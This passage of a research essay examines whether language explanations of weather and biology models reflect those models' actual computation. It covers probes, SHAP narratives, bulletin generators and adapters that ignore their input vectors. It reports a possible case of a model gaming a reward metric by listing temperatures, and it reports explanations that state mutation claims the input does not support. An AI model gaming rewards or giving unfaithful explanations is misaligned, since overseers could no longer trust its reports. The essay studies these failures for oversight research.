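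A linear probe can easily fit the labels it is trained on. One layer of GraphCast, for example, has about 21 million activations, and a probe on the whole layer has a weight for each. If people label 10,000 forecasts "ridge weakening" or "ridge holding", some setting of those weights reproduces every label exactly, as long as no forecast's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. This would be true even if the labels came from coin flips. Similarly, Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation.

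Testing on held-out data rules out the worst dictionaries, such as one fitted to coin flips, which would fail on new forecasts. It doesn't rule out a dictionary in which "ridge weakening" refers to a pattern that usually accompanies weakening ridges, or one in which it refers to whatever makes meteorologists say that a ridge is weakening. If the meteorologists make systematic mistakes, this last dictionary will match their labels better than the intended one does, even on held-out data.

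Researchers might settle which dictionary is right by intervening on the network, but they can't settle it by collecting more labels of the same kind. For example, they could strengthen the pattern called "ridge" and check whether the storm's predicted track responds as it would to a stronger ridge.

### How much 150 words can carry

Even a correct dictionary has to leave out nearly everything. One weather state in Lam and colleagues' design has 235,680,480 values. A word from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. A 150-word explanation therefore carries at most 150 × 15.6 ≈ 2,340 bits, or about one bit for every 100,000 values. Real sentences carry less because grammar and subject matter make many words predictable.

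This comparison exaggerates the problem, since the values are highly correlated. Temperature and pressure change gradually from one grid point to the next, so the state contains far fewer independent facts than values. Models of chemistry show a similar pattern. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated that the models' representations of molecules and materials could be described with roughly five to ten variables, depending on the dataset. However, they averaged each representation over all the atoms in a structure, which removes local detail, and the atmosphere may well need many more variables.

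An overseer also rarely wants the whole state. Specifying one of GraphCast's 1,038,240 grid points takes about 20 bits, so a ten-day storm track with a position every six hours takes 40 × 20 = 800 bits. That is about a third of the most that 150 words could carry. Reporting whether the diamond is in the room takes only one bit, and the human simulator gets that bit wrong, so its error is not due to a lack of space.

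An explanation can hold only a couple of thousand bits, and this limit matters most for problems that nobody asks about. An adapter trained on meteorologists' captions will tend to use those bits for what meteorologists usually mention. Overseers can learn more by asking follow-up questions, but only about things they think to ask about and have words for.

### Whether different models arrive at similar representations

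An ontology mismatch would be less of a worry if networks trained on different data tended to represent the world in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that they increasingly do. Pictures and text both record the same world, and on this view models that get better at either move towards a shared statistical model of it. A simple function should then be enough to convert one model's representations into another's, and a language adapter relies on such a conversion.

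Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models by their nearest neighbours. For each captioned picture, they found the pictures that a vision model places closest to it and the captions that a language model places closest to its caption. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall from 1 is noise or a real difference.

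There is also a proof that a network trained on pictures and one trained on descriptions converge in an idealised world, where every event has exactly one picture and one description and no information is lost. The proof covers networks that learn to tell observations that occur close together from observations drawn at random. In the ideal case, the inner product of such a network's representations of observations a and b, which measures their similarity, is log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] plus a constant. P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. These probabilities are the same for the pictures as for the descriptions, so both networks arrive at the same similarities.

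Weather captions are far from that ideal. A caption holds at most 2,340 bits, while the state it describes has 236 million values, so a vast number of different states must share each caption. Huh and colleagues expect the representations of two kinds of data to align only as closely as their shared information allows, and they found that more detailed captions aligned better with images. Their argument covers only models that have to do many different tasks. They note that specialised systems, such as one that keeps a car in its lane, may find shortcuts that bear little relation to anything else. A weather model is specialised too, although the whole atmosphere is a broad subject.

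Edamadaka and colleagues compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Models that were better at predicting the energy of materials had representations closer to the best model's. Even general language models aligned strongly with chemistry models when both read molecules in the same standard text notation. But on large molecules unlike most of the models' training data, nearly all the models performed poorly while their representations became more alike overall. They agreed because they had left out the same information. Two weather models might likewise agree about a record-breaking storm and both be wrong.

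On familiar materials, training data influenced the models' representations more than architecture did. If that also holds for weather, two forecasting models trained on ERA5 might have similar representations partly because they learned from the same archive, including its errors.

Researchers disagree about how much of the measured convergence is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some measures of similarity rise when networks get wider, even if the networks have nothing in common. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers adds another bias, because deeper networks have more pairs. To correct for both, they shuffled one model's data so that its items no longer matched the other's, and used the resulting scores as a baseline. After this correction, convergence in the overall shape of the representations largely disappeared.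 The models' representations still had similar sets of neighbouring items, but the distances between neighbours did not match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction for choosing the best layers can remove the overall trend, so they consider the question open.

The agreement about neighbours may also be fairly coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that when the sample grew from 1,024 items to millions, vision and language models agreed less about each item's few closest neighbours, while agreement about the nearest 1% held steady. An adapter for a weather model might therefore be able to tell a hurricane from a calm day but not from a slightly different hurricane. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that similarity alone can't establish what a representation is about, and argues that researchers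 need to look at how the model uses it.

The closest test to weather forecasting gives mixed results. Kucukahmetler, Hemmann and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters*, trained several kinds of network to predict seven simple systems, including a double pendulum and a three-variable model of chaotic convection. They described each state by its similarity to a fixed set of reference states, so that they could compare networks with different internal coordinates. Networks of the same type tended to resemble each other, and higher alignment generally accompanied higher accuracy. However, transformers forecast well even though their representations differed from those of the other types. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) reports that full-scale weather models share some behaviours, while other behaviours seem tied to particular architectures.

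If convergence extends to weather models, it would weaken the case against penalising complexity, because a shorter dictionary would make a direct translator simpler. The training loss would still be the same for a direct translator and a human simulator. Convergence would help least with patterns that a weather model has learned but people have never described, because a language model trained on human text has had little chance to learn them.

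## Explanations written from a model's outputs

Most text about non-linguistic models comes from a separate program that works from the finished output and never receives the model's activations. Anything the program adds about how the model reached that output is therefore a guess.

### From forecast fields to a bulletin

The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, issues a bulletin for sailors called the Shipping Forecast, which covers 31 sea areas. Each area's entry uses a fixed vocabulary to give the next 24 hours' wind direction on an eight-point compass, wind strength on the Beaufort scale, sea state, visibility and a few words on the weather. Steele, Monti and colleagues (2025), in *The Promising Potential of Vision Language Models*, tested whether a vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text, could write these entries directly from forecast data.

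They turned the forecast for one quantity in one sea area into a one-second video of 24 frames, one for each hour, with colours representing the values. They paired about 1,500 of these videos with the bulletins meteorologists had issued, and fine-tuned Amazon's Nova Lite model to write the bulletin text from the video. Training a separate model for each quantity worked better than training one for all of them. Replacing the continuous colour scale with a few colours that matched the bulletin's own categories raised the F1 score for weather type from 21.2% to 40.5%.

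F1 counts exact word matches with the meteorologists' text, so a correct forecast in different words scores lower. The video model averaged 52% across sea state, visibility, weather and wind. A larger language model that received the forecast data as written text, with extra expert knowledge built in, scored 62%. The video model's lower score came mostly from leaving things out. For sea state, 89% of the words it wrote matched the meteorologists' text, but it produced only 44% of the words in that text.

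Most of the video models scored higher when training continued well past the usual stopping point, even though their validation loss was higher. Steele and colleagues attribute this to memorised word patterns, which help when scoring requires exact wording.

The forecast data came from conventional physics-based models, but the same method would work on output from a neural network like GraphCast. If both predicted the same winds and waves, the bulletin would be the same, so it can't contain information about how either model made its prediction. The Shipping Forecast isn't meant to provide that information, and sailors don't need it.

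### Forecast discussions and how researchers score them

Local offices of the US National Weather Service publish Area Forecast Discussions, in which forecasters explain why they expect the weather to change. In *SynopticBench*, Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal (2026) paired 1,367,041 discussions from 117 locations with forecasts from the Global Forecast System, a physics-based model. They drew each forecast as a map of temperature, wind and the height of the 500-millibar pressure level, averaged over two days, with a yellow box around the local area.

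Forecasters write about much more than such a map can show. Higgins and colleagues therefore kept only sentences about features such as ridges, troughs and fronts, and removed those that named other forecasting models. They fine-tuned four vision-language models on the remaining 457,230 training examples.

Their metric, SPACE, finds each mention of high or low pressure, links it to a place, and looks for a similar mention in the forecaster's text. It measures whether the matched mentions have the same balance of highs and lows in both texts, then multiplies that number by the share of all mentions that have a match. In one test case, two of four mentions matched and both were highs, so the score was 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The local score compares texts for one location, and the aggregate score pools all locations for the same forecast.

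| Source of the text | Local score | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 0.263 | 0.629 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.201 | 0.669 |
| Old discussion from the same place and month | 0.201 | 0.681 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B without the map | 0.175 | 0.569 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B with the map, not fine-tuned | 0.119 | 0.649 |

The old discussions were picked at random from the training set, so the people who wrote them had never seen the forecast in question. They still had the highest aggregate score of anything tested. LLaMA did better on the local score without the map than with it. All four fine-tuned models beat the old discussions on the local score, which suggests that they learned something from the maps. However, a discussion can score well by giving sensible reasons, even if it contains no information about the forecast.

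SPACE also misses errors outside the category it is checking. For Columbia, South Carolina, one fine-tuned model described a trough where the forecaster had described a ridge, and scored zero. It also mentioned an inch of snow, which the map could not have shown, but this did not affect the score.

Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026), in *AFDBench*, used Google's WeatherNext 2, a forecasting model that is itself a neural network. They collected 7,732 discussions from 13 offices and paired each with the model's forecast for that office at a single time, given as a list of values such as temperature, wind and pressure. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which it wrote four versions for each input and learned to favour those with higher rewards. They tested it on 1,033 discussions from two offices left out of training.

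Their Input-Grounding metric measures agreement with the forecast data by averaging three checks:

- whether any number in the text is within 3°F of the forecast temperature, with half marks for 10°F
- whether the correct wind direction appears
- whether the text correctly identifies high or low pressure

Reinforcement learning raised this score from 0.881 to 0.940, but the reward used nearly the same checks as the score. The temperature reward was already at its maximum at the first training step, so the gain probably came from more reliable mentions of wind and pressure. The temperature check is also easy to pass by accident. If the forecast is 68°F, a discussion that predicts 45°F and a 70% chance of rain passes, because 70 is within three of 68.

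The model might be gaming the reward by listing many temperatures. Singh and colleagues consider this possibility, but take the model's score on the two unseen offices as a sign that it really interprets its input. That score doesn't rule out gaming, because listing many temperatures would work just as well for a new office.

The other two metrics compare the generated text with the forecaster's. Style-Align measures how many of the forecaster's technical words, from a list of 11 that includes "ridge" and "trough", also appear in the generated text. It rose from 0.318 to 0.619, mainly because training rewarded the professional format and vocabulary. The second metric, the share of the forecaster's numbers that the model reproduced, stayed at about 14% because forecasters write about several days and the model's input covers one moment.

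### Whose reasons these are

A generated discussion could get every number right, use all the right words and still be wrong about why WeatherNext 2 made its forecast. None of these metrics would detect this error, because they compare the text only with the forecast or with text written by people.

Each AFDBench training example includes a "Thinking" section before the discussion. Singh and colleagues call this section the meteorological chain of thought. They took it from the human forecaster's synopsis, so it records a person's reasoning about the weather. WeatherNext 2 made its forecast separately, and the language model has no information about how it did so. In Christiano and colleagues' terms, the language model is a human simulator by design, since it has none of WeatherNext 2's activations to translate.

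In an example for Louisville, Kentucky, the generated reasoning mentions a low-pressure system approaching from the Ozarks, a highland region mostly in Missouri and Arkansas. The language model could not have found this system in its input, which covers only conditions at Louisville. It may have been a good guess, since forecasters in Louisville often have reason to write about weather arriving from the west.

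*A Modular LLM-Agent System for Transparent Multi-Parameter Weather Interpretation* (2025) makes a stronger claim. It presents AI-Meteorologist, which turns numerical forecasts into reports, and claims that the system reveals the underlying atmospheric drivers. A report may well be right that a cold front will bring the rain but, as with the weakening ridge, this doesn't explain how the model made its forecast.

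### Scoring how much each input contributed

Attribution methods measure how a model's inputs affect its output. SHAP, the most widely used method for tables of data, assigns each input a share of the prediction.

Suppose a small model predicts 9 mm of rain from today's humidity, pressure and wind, while its average prediction is 2 mm. Setting humidity to today's value, with the other inputs left at typical values, raises the prediction from 2 to 5 mm. Setting only pressure raises it to 3 mm. Setting both raises it to 10 mm, and today's wind lowers it by 1 mm in every case. Humidity's contribution therefore depends on whether pressure comes before or after it. SHAP averages over all six possible orders of the three inputs:

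| Order | Humidity | Pressure | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity before pressure (three orders) | +3 | +5 | −1 |
| Pressure before humidity (three orders) | +7 | +1 | −1 |
| Average, which is the SHAP value | +5 | +3 | −1 |

The SHAP values add up to the prediction: 2 + 5 + 3 − 1 = 9 mm. In general, the value for input i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of inputs that come before i in an order, and v(S) is the average prediction with only those inputs set to their actual values.

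These values are correct, but "humidity added 5 mm" doesn't describe any step in the model. Humidity adds 3 mm alone and pressure adds 1 mm alone, while together they add 8 mm. The extra 4 mm appears only when both are present, and SHAP gives half to each. SHAP also uses only the model's predictions, so a model that multiplies humidity by pressure and one that looks up the answer in a table would get the same SHAP values if their predictions always agreed.

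Three inputs require predictions for 2³ = 8 combinations, but 20 inputs require more than a million. A global weather model has hundreds of millions of inputs, so researchers need approximations or other attribution methods. *GeoXplain* (2026) displays attributions for the weather model Aurora as maps.

### Turning the scores into a story

Few people can interpret a SHAP value of +0.13, so researchers have language models turn the scores into stories. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) give the language model an applicant's details, the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, and the averages for successful applicants. One resulting letter to a loan applicant lists their 48-month repayment period as the main factor against them, compared with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants.

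Readers tend to find such narratives much clearer than the raw scores. In a clinical system, *NEURON* (2026) reports 0.807 for narratives and 0.558 for the SHAP values themselves on criteria meant to reflect human judgement. This difference is evidence only that the narratives are more plausible to readers, since they contain no more information about the model than the SHAP values do.

A narrative can also suggest a process that the scores don't show. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) compares two write-ups of the same SHAP values for a loan. The plain version lists each input with its score. The narrative begins, "It starts by looking at the requested credit amount of 3,632 EUR", and then presents the applicant's age as a counterweight. The SHAP values don't show that the model looked at the amount first, or took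 the inputs in any order. Cedro and Martens recommend narratives because connected causes and effects are easier to follow, but those connections also make the text read like a record of the model's reasoning.

*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) introduced automatic checks for these narratives. A second language model extracts each input's rank, sign and value from the story, and a program compares them with the SHAP table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) adds a loop that sends any mismatches with the table back to the model that wrote the story for correction. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that they assume the table itself is right.

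Even this limited kind of accuracy isn't guaranteed. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five language models on data about credit, employment and education, and found that certain input values tended to trigger plausible but false statements. Because those values were more common in some social groups than others, some groups received less accurate explanations. Using a more accurate language model removed that disparity.

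The explanation of why an input mattered usually comes from outside the SHAP table. In one example from Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, the table shows only that a football team's many fouls lowered its predicted chance of an award, and the narrative adds that people don't generally appreciate aggressive play. The researchers had asked the language model to suggest such reasons. They explored testing them by perplexity, which measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. For example, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

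A perplexity check can catch some absurd explanations, but it favours text that resembles what people usually write. If a predictor had wrongly learned that exercise is harmful, the check would flag an accurate account of that error, which an overseer would want to see, and pass a conventional explanation about health.

### What a randomised predictor can show

*DISSOLVR* (Ramani, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such narratives depend on the predictor at all. The DISSOLVR model uses thousands of small decision trees to predict how well a chemical dissolves. Gemini 3.1 Pro then writes an explanation in six stages, and is given the predicted value only at the third, after it has interpreted the SHAP values. It also receives statistics on the paths through the trees and the weights from a layer that compares the chemical with the solvent, which is slightly more information than is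 usually used to write a SHAP narrative.

The researchers ran a version of the randomisation test for faithfulness. They generated explanations for 30 cases from the trained predictor and from a randomly initialised copy, using the same prompts. A language model then rated how much each pair agreed, from 1 to 5. The average was 1.83, with the lowest agreement on conclusions (1.37) and the highest on which points the explanations covered (2.53).

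The pairs should have agreed much more if Gemini had been writing textbook chemistry regardless of the scores, so the result is good evidence that the text depends on the data in the prompt. But part of the disagreement may reflect the predicted solubility, which is also in the prompt, because a different prediction would change the conclusion even if the reasons were generic.

Ramani and colleagues go further and call the narratives strictly faithful to the evidence supplied. Even if they are right, the control can't show that the evidence describes the predictor's computation. A language model that carefully described tables of random numbers would also produce a different story for each one. In the rainfall example, a narrative could accurately report +5 for humidity and +3 for pressure but omit that half of their joint effect appears only when both are present.

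One of DISSOLVR's examples has a similar problem. For the drug bezafibrate in an alcohol, Gemini's explanation correctly reports that the predictor's comparison layer gives most weight to the drug's flexibility and the solvent's polarity, and suggests how the solvent might accommodate the drug's changes of shape. But the SHAP value for all the interaction terms together was only +0.0024, compared with +0.2922 for temperature and related terms, so those weights explain little of this prediction.

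Twenty-two chemists rated the explanations 3.75 out of 5 on average. After they read the explanations, their agreement with the predictions rose from 3.58 to 3.75. Whether that is an improvement depends on which predictions they came to trust, because the test selects eight accurate predictions and seven that are wrong by more than a factor of ten. A useful explanation should make chemists trust those seven less.

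### Useful text without access to the model

Text written from outputs works well for communicating a forecast, because a reader can check it against the data. It can also reveal outputs that make no physical sense. In the northern hemisphere, winds blow anticlockwise around a low, so a bulletin that puts strong easterly winds just south of a deep low should make a forecaster suspicious. Checking the original fields would show whether the error is in the forecast or the text.

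A language model trained on human bulletins might hide this kind of fault by replacing the strange wind with a more usual one, since forecasters rarely write about impossible weather. The separate models in the Shipping Forecast study may be less prone to this, because the one that writes about wind doesn't receive the pressure data and so can't adjust the wind to match it.

The bezafibrate example also contains a physical error that is easy to see in writing. DISSOLVR's prediction was close to the measured solubility, but it used an estimated melting point of about 301 K, when the real value is about 459 K. The prediction was for 323 K, so by that estimate the drug would already have melted. The explainer's automatic check for unusual values missed this because it compares inputs only with the training data. Ramani and colleagues caught the error by comparing the estimate with the measured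 melting point.

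## Language adapters, and whether they use what the model represents

A language adapter gives the language model access to the specialist model's own representations, which a bulletin writer doesn't have. The language model could then describe what the specialist model computed, as well as what its output looks like. But training may not teach the language model to use those representations, and the language model can often score well without them.

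### How an adapter works

*TS-Reasoner* (Yu, Zhao and Zhou, 2025), a system that answers questions about time series, has the usual design. It connects TimesFM, a forecasting model with 200 million parameters, to the language model Qwen2.5-7B, and keeps TimesFM's weights frozen.

Suppose someone asks about 320 hourly temperature readings. The program subtracts their average, rescales them if necessary and cuts them into ten patches of 32. TimesFM turns each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers. Qwen represents each word of its prompt as a list of 3,584 numbers, so the adapter, a single-layer network, converts each TimesFM list to that length. The program inserts the ten converted lists at a placeholder in the prompt, and Qwen processes them like ten extra words. The program also puts the average in the prompt as text, so Qwen can answer some questions about the general level of the series without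 TimesFM.

In training, the system first learns to write captions for 120,000 time series, then learns from 30,000 questions and instructions. Templates supplied 100,000 of the captions, and GPT-4.1 wrote the other 20,000 from plots of the data, so those 20,000 contain nothing about what TimesFM computed. Training adjusts about 7.3 billion weights, nearly all of them in the language model. A matrix that turns 1,280 numbers into 3,584 has only about 4.6 million weights.

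*BIOVERSE* (Tsou, Ozery-Flato and colleagues, 2025) applies the design to proteins, small molecules and single cells. It compresses each item into one vector. It first trains only the adapter, with both the specialist and the language model frozen, and later also trains a small set of extra weights inside the language model. These two systems are for people who want answers about their data, but other researchers have trained adapters on internal activations specifically for oversight.

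### What the training loss rewards

Both systems learn by predicting a reference answer one word at a time. The loss for one answer is

L = − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | z, q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where z is the adapter's output, q is the rest of the prompt, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the words of the answer. The loss falls when the language model gives the correct next word a higher probability, whether that comes from z, from q or from the words before it.

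A language model trained on many captions like "The storm turns north because the ridge weakens" will already assign a high probability to "weakens" after "because the ridge". If "weakens" and "holds" were equally likely at that point, reading the state of the ridge from the weather model's activations would save one bit in predicting the word. The rest of the caption is mostly standard phrasing, which the language model can learn without the activations.

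The most that the vectors can save on average is a quantity called conditional mutual information:

I(T; Z | Q) = H(T | Q) − H(T | Q, Z)

H(T | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer T that remains after reading the text Q, and H(T | Q, Z) is the uncertainty that remains when the vectors Z are also available. If the text settles the answer, both terms are zero, and a language model can predict the answer just as well without using the vectors.

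Tsou and colleagues also tried a contrastive loss, which an adapter can't reduce by guessing from text. For each protein i in a batch, the adapter's vector has to resemble that protein's description more closely than it resembles the others:

L = −log [exp(s(zᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, tⱼ)/τ)]

Here tⱼ is a vector for the j-th description, s is cosine similarity and τ is a learned scale. They average this loss with the same loss in the other direction, from descriptions to proteins. An adapter that ignored its input would do no better than chance.

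However, this training never has the language model write from the vectors. On four kinds of protein question, another language model gave its answers an average rating of 0.01. The same language model scored 0.03 without an adapter, when given the protein's sequence as text. A short second stage of training with the usual word-by-word loss raised the average to 0.33, but that loss again lets the language model rely on text.

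Vision-language models have the same weakness. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) covers an extreme form, in which a model answers questions about an image it never received. Its answers then come entirely from the language prior and the wording of the question. A good score on questions about images is therefore hard to interpret unless the model has also been tested on the same questions without the images.

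Yu and colleagues made a similar comparison for time series. On a multiple-choice test, TS-Reasoner scored 54.8% and Qwen alone, reading the numbers as text, scored 46.7%. When they removed TimesFM and trained the adapter on the raw patches, the score was still 51.8%. TimesFM therefore accounts for about three of the eight points gained, and the rest comes from the training and the way the data enters the prompt. Replacing TimesFM with MOMENT, another time-series model, lowered the score to 45.7%, which is worse than using no time-series model.

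A language model that reads raw patches well analyzes the data independently of TimesFM. It may describe the series correctly, but it has no information about how TimesFM represents the series. To learn why TimesFM made a forecast, an overseer needs the part of the answer that depends on TimesFM.

Tsou and colleagues claim that their adapter gives more faithful reasons for identifying a cell than a list of genes alone. Their example is an explanation that identifies a monocyte, a type of white blood cell, from genes such as TYROBP. The prompt contained both the cell's vector and a list of its most active genes, so the language model could have taken the genes it mentioned from the list. Keeping the list and swapping in another cell's vector would help show whether the explanation depends on the vector.

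### Six biology systems under test

Fang and colleagues studied six systems that answer questions about DNA, proteins or cells, and ran swaps of this kind on five of them. In all six, they shuffled one biological input at a time while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. Where shuffling made little difference, they used probes to check whether the vectors contained the answer. Finally, they compared the systems' written reasoning with the inputs it was supposed to describe.

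BioReason predicts which of 37 diseases a mutation contributes to. It receives vectors from the DNA model Evo2 for the normal and mutated sequences, and text that names the chromosome, the gene and the other genes in the same biological pathway. BioReason-Pro predicts protein functions from ESM3's vectors, text from InterPro (a database of protein families), and a list of likely functions from another model, GO-GPT.

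The scores below use different scales, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| System and task | Score with real → shuffled input | Source the answer matched in conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| BioReason, disease | 0.847 → 0.847 | Text, 97.9% |
| BioReason-Pro, protein function | 0.855 → 0.856 | GO-GPT's text, 99.7% |
| ChatNT, splice sites in DNA | 0.988 → 0.502 | Not tested |
| Prot2Text-V2, protein description | Falls by 0.177 | Protein vectors, 97.0% |
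| CellWhisperer, lung cell type | 0.84 → 0.25 | Cell vector, 96.1% |
| Cell2Sentence-Scale, cell type | 0.446 → 0.351 | Gene list, 93.7% |

Each conflict combines inputs from two different genomes, proteins or cells. When BioReason received one genome's vectors and another's text, its answer nearly always matched the text. BioReason-Pro's 99.7% comes from conflicts in which only GO-GPT's text came from a different protein, while InterPro's text came from the same protein as the vectors. In a cleaner comparison of 106 conflicts, both kinds of text came from one protein and the vectors from another, and the answers matched the text 98.1% of the time.

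The other systems do use their biological inputs. Prot2Text-V2 described the protein whose vectors it received even when the prompt named a different one. CellWhisperer, which turns a cell's gene activity into a vector, assigned a higher probability to the answer that matched the vector even when the prompt listed another cell's 1,000 most active genes. Cell2Sentence-Scale has no adapter and reads its gene list as text, but its answers also depended on the list.

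ChatNT's fall to 0.502 on shuffled DNA shows that it responds to the sequence, but doesn't show that it makes mistakes. Half of the test questions were about DNA with no splice site (a place where the cell cuts and rejoins its RNA). Shuffling destroys most real splice sites, so "no" would usually be the right answer for shuffled DNA, but the scoring still used the original labels. The conflicts avoid this problem because every input in them is real.

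The DNA affected some of BioReason's answers, even though the model's accuracy didn't change. Shuffling changed 101 of its 1,449 answers. Of these, 35 went from right to wrong, 36 from wrong to right and 30 from one wrong disease to another. Repeating the original prompts changed nothing, so the DNA vectors must have caused the changes. BioReason-Pro's list of functions changed for 46.8% of proteins, but about as many lists got better as got worse.

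The vectors in these two systems change the answer without making it more accurate, much like the random seed in the Alignment Research Center's counterexample. So if a tester gives a weather adapter the model's activations for a different storm, the new caption has to fit that storm as well as differ from the old caption.

### Whether the unused vectors held the answer

Fang and colleagues tested whether Evo2's vectors contained anything useful about disease. They used 165 questions in which identical text came with different genomes and different diseases, so the text alone could not always give the answer. A probe on Evo2's vectors was right 73.6% of the time and a probe on the adapter's output 73.5%, so the adapter had kept the information. But always choosing the most common disease for a given text was right 70.8% of the time, so the probes' advantage was small. Most of it came from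 one gene, PRNP, which accounted for 98 of the questions.

BioReason did worse than either method. Across training runs with different settings, its supervised versions answered roughly 42% to 58% of these questions correctly. Even so, the case that Evo2 held a lot of unused information about disease is fairly weak.

The evidence is stronger for proteins. Fang and colleagues chose 540 proteins from families whose members have different functions, so that knowing a protein's family name wasn't enough to tell its function. They scored predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would score about 0.5.

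| Property | Probe on ESM3's vectors | Probe on the adapter's output | BioReason-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme activity | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.729 |
| Place in the cell | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.890 |
| DNA binding | 0.830 | 0.898 | 0.736 |

The gap is large for DNA binding, where the information reached the language model in a form a simple probe could extract. For enzyme activity, a probe on the adapter's output did slightly worse than BioReason-Pro. These probes were trained on labelled examples of each property, and their success doesn't show that a language model could easily learn to use the same information.

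Further training didn't make BioReason use the DNA more. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 0.823 to 0.847, but shuffling the DNA lowered accuracy by only 0.009 before this training and not at all after it. Across 42 versions with different sizes and training settings, the more accurate ones did not consistently use the DNA more. By contrast, the larger version of Cell2Sentence-Scale was more accurate and relied more on the genes that distinguish cell types.

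### Reasoning about a mutation the model has not read

BioReason writes out its reasoning before it names a disease, starting with which DNA base changed into which. The version trained with reinforcement learning gave the same change, T to C, for all 145 questions held out from training, even when the DNA was shuffled. T to C was the most common change in the training data.

Always writing the most common mutation gave the right answer on eight (7.2%) of the 111 questions where a single base had changed. The earlier version named a variety of mutations and responded somewhat to the DNA, but it was right on only four.

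This kind of explanation is particularly misleading for an overseer because it begins with a precise claim about the evidence and usually ends with the correct disease, so a reader would have little reason to doubt the claim. An overseer can find the error by checking the mutation against the DNA, or by reading many explanations together and noticing that the mutation never changes.

BioReason-Pro's explanations sometimes contradict its answers. Fang and colleagues examined 53 conflicts in which one protein's InterPro text implied a function that the other inputs did not support. All 53 explanations repeated the relevant InterPro entry, and 23 also described the function in other words, but none of the answers included it. In one case, the model described a part of the protein that recognises DNA, then left DNA binding out of its answer. A monitor could catch this contradiction without access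 to the vectors, although these prompts contained conflicting evidence by design.

A system that uses its input can still give poor explanations of its answers. When Fang and colleagues asked Cell2Sentence-Scale for the genes its answers were based on, it listed about 65 per cell. Most were ribosomal genes, which are active in nearly every cell and so are little help in identifying its type. Only 10.6% of the listed genes were markers of the correct cell type, compared with 16.2% of genes selected at random from the same input. Among the first five genes listed, 21.6% were markers. Asking for reasons also lowered the system's accuracy from 0.45 to 0.41.

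When Cell2Sentence-Scale chose the wrong cell type, its first five genes matched markers of that type 24.2% of the time, against 9.9% for random genes. Those genes may have led the model to the wrong answer, in which case they faithfully explain the mistake, or the model may have given them to justify an answer it had already chosen. Removing the genes from those inputs would help show which happened.

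ChatNT is the reverse of BioReason in that it uses its input well but gives almost no explanation. In *Tool-Augmented On-Policy Distillation for LLM Domain Adaptation in Sequence-Based Omics Tasks*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 17 language models to make predictions about biological sequences and give their evidence. ChatNT predicted chemical marks on DNA with a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but its responses included none of the evidence on the experts' checklist. The specialised scientific models averaged 47 tokens (words or word pieces) per response, compared with 857 for the general ones.

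Ying and colleagues suggest that such models rely on shortcuts in the data. ChatNT may do so, but its lack of explanations isn't good evidence of that, because it was trained largely on short answers. The checklist measures whether an explanation contains the expected biology, but a model could produce all of it without having used any of it to reach its answer.

### Why some systems used their vectors

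The main difference Fang and colleagues found is in the text available during training. For BioReason, looking up each gene's most common disease in a table gives the right answer to 93.2% of the test questions. Every training prompt names the gene, so the DNA could add at most 6.8 percentage points to the accuracy of that rule. BioReason-Pro's training prompts also always included text that could predict the answer.

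The vectors are the only sequence-specific information in ChatNT's training questions. CellWhisperer received a cell's vector in every training conversation. Prot2Text-V2's prompts can include the protein's name and species, but its developers independently replaced each with "unknown" 80% of the time. Both were missing in 64% of training steps, so the language model had to learn to use the vectors.

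This is what the conditional mutual information predicts, but it isn't proof. Fang and colleagues call it an observation because the systems also differ in size, design, training data and task. A controlled test would be to retrain BioReason with the gene names hidden most of the time and change nothing else.

The same problem could arise in a weather adapter whose prompt includes the date and region, or a bulletin from the day before. Hiding these at random during training would be easy and would make the adapter more likely to use the activations. It wouldn't ensure that the adapter reports why the weather model made its forecast, since the captions would still contain meteorologists' reasons.

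### Teaching BioReason to read the mutation

Fang and colleagues tried a more direct remedy. They trained new versions of BioReason to write a short line before naming the disease. The line named the original and changed bases, which only the vectors contained. The words of that line and of the disease got extra weight in the loss.

The extra training seemed to work. With windows of 257 bases around the mutation, the new version named the right change in 67.1% of held-out questions, compared with 8.0% for a version without the extra training. Shuffling the DNA reduced accuracy to 12.2%, which is strong evidence that its answers depended on the vectors.

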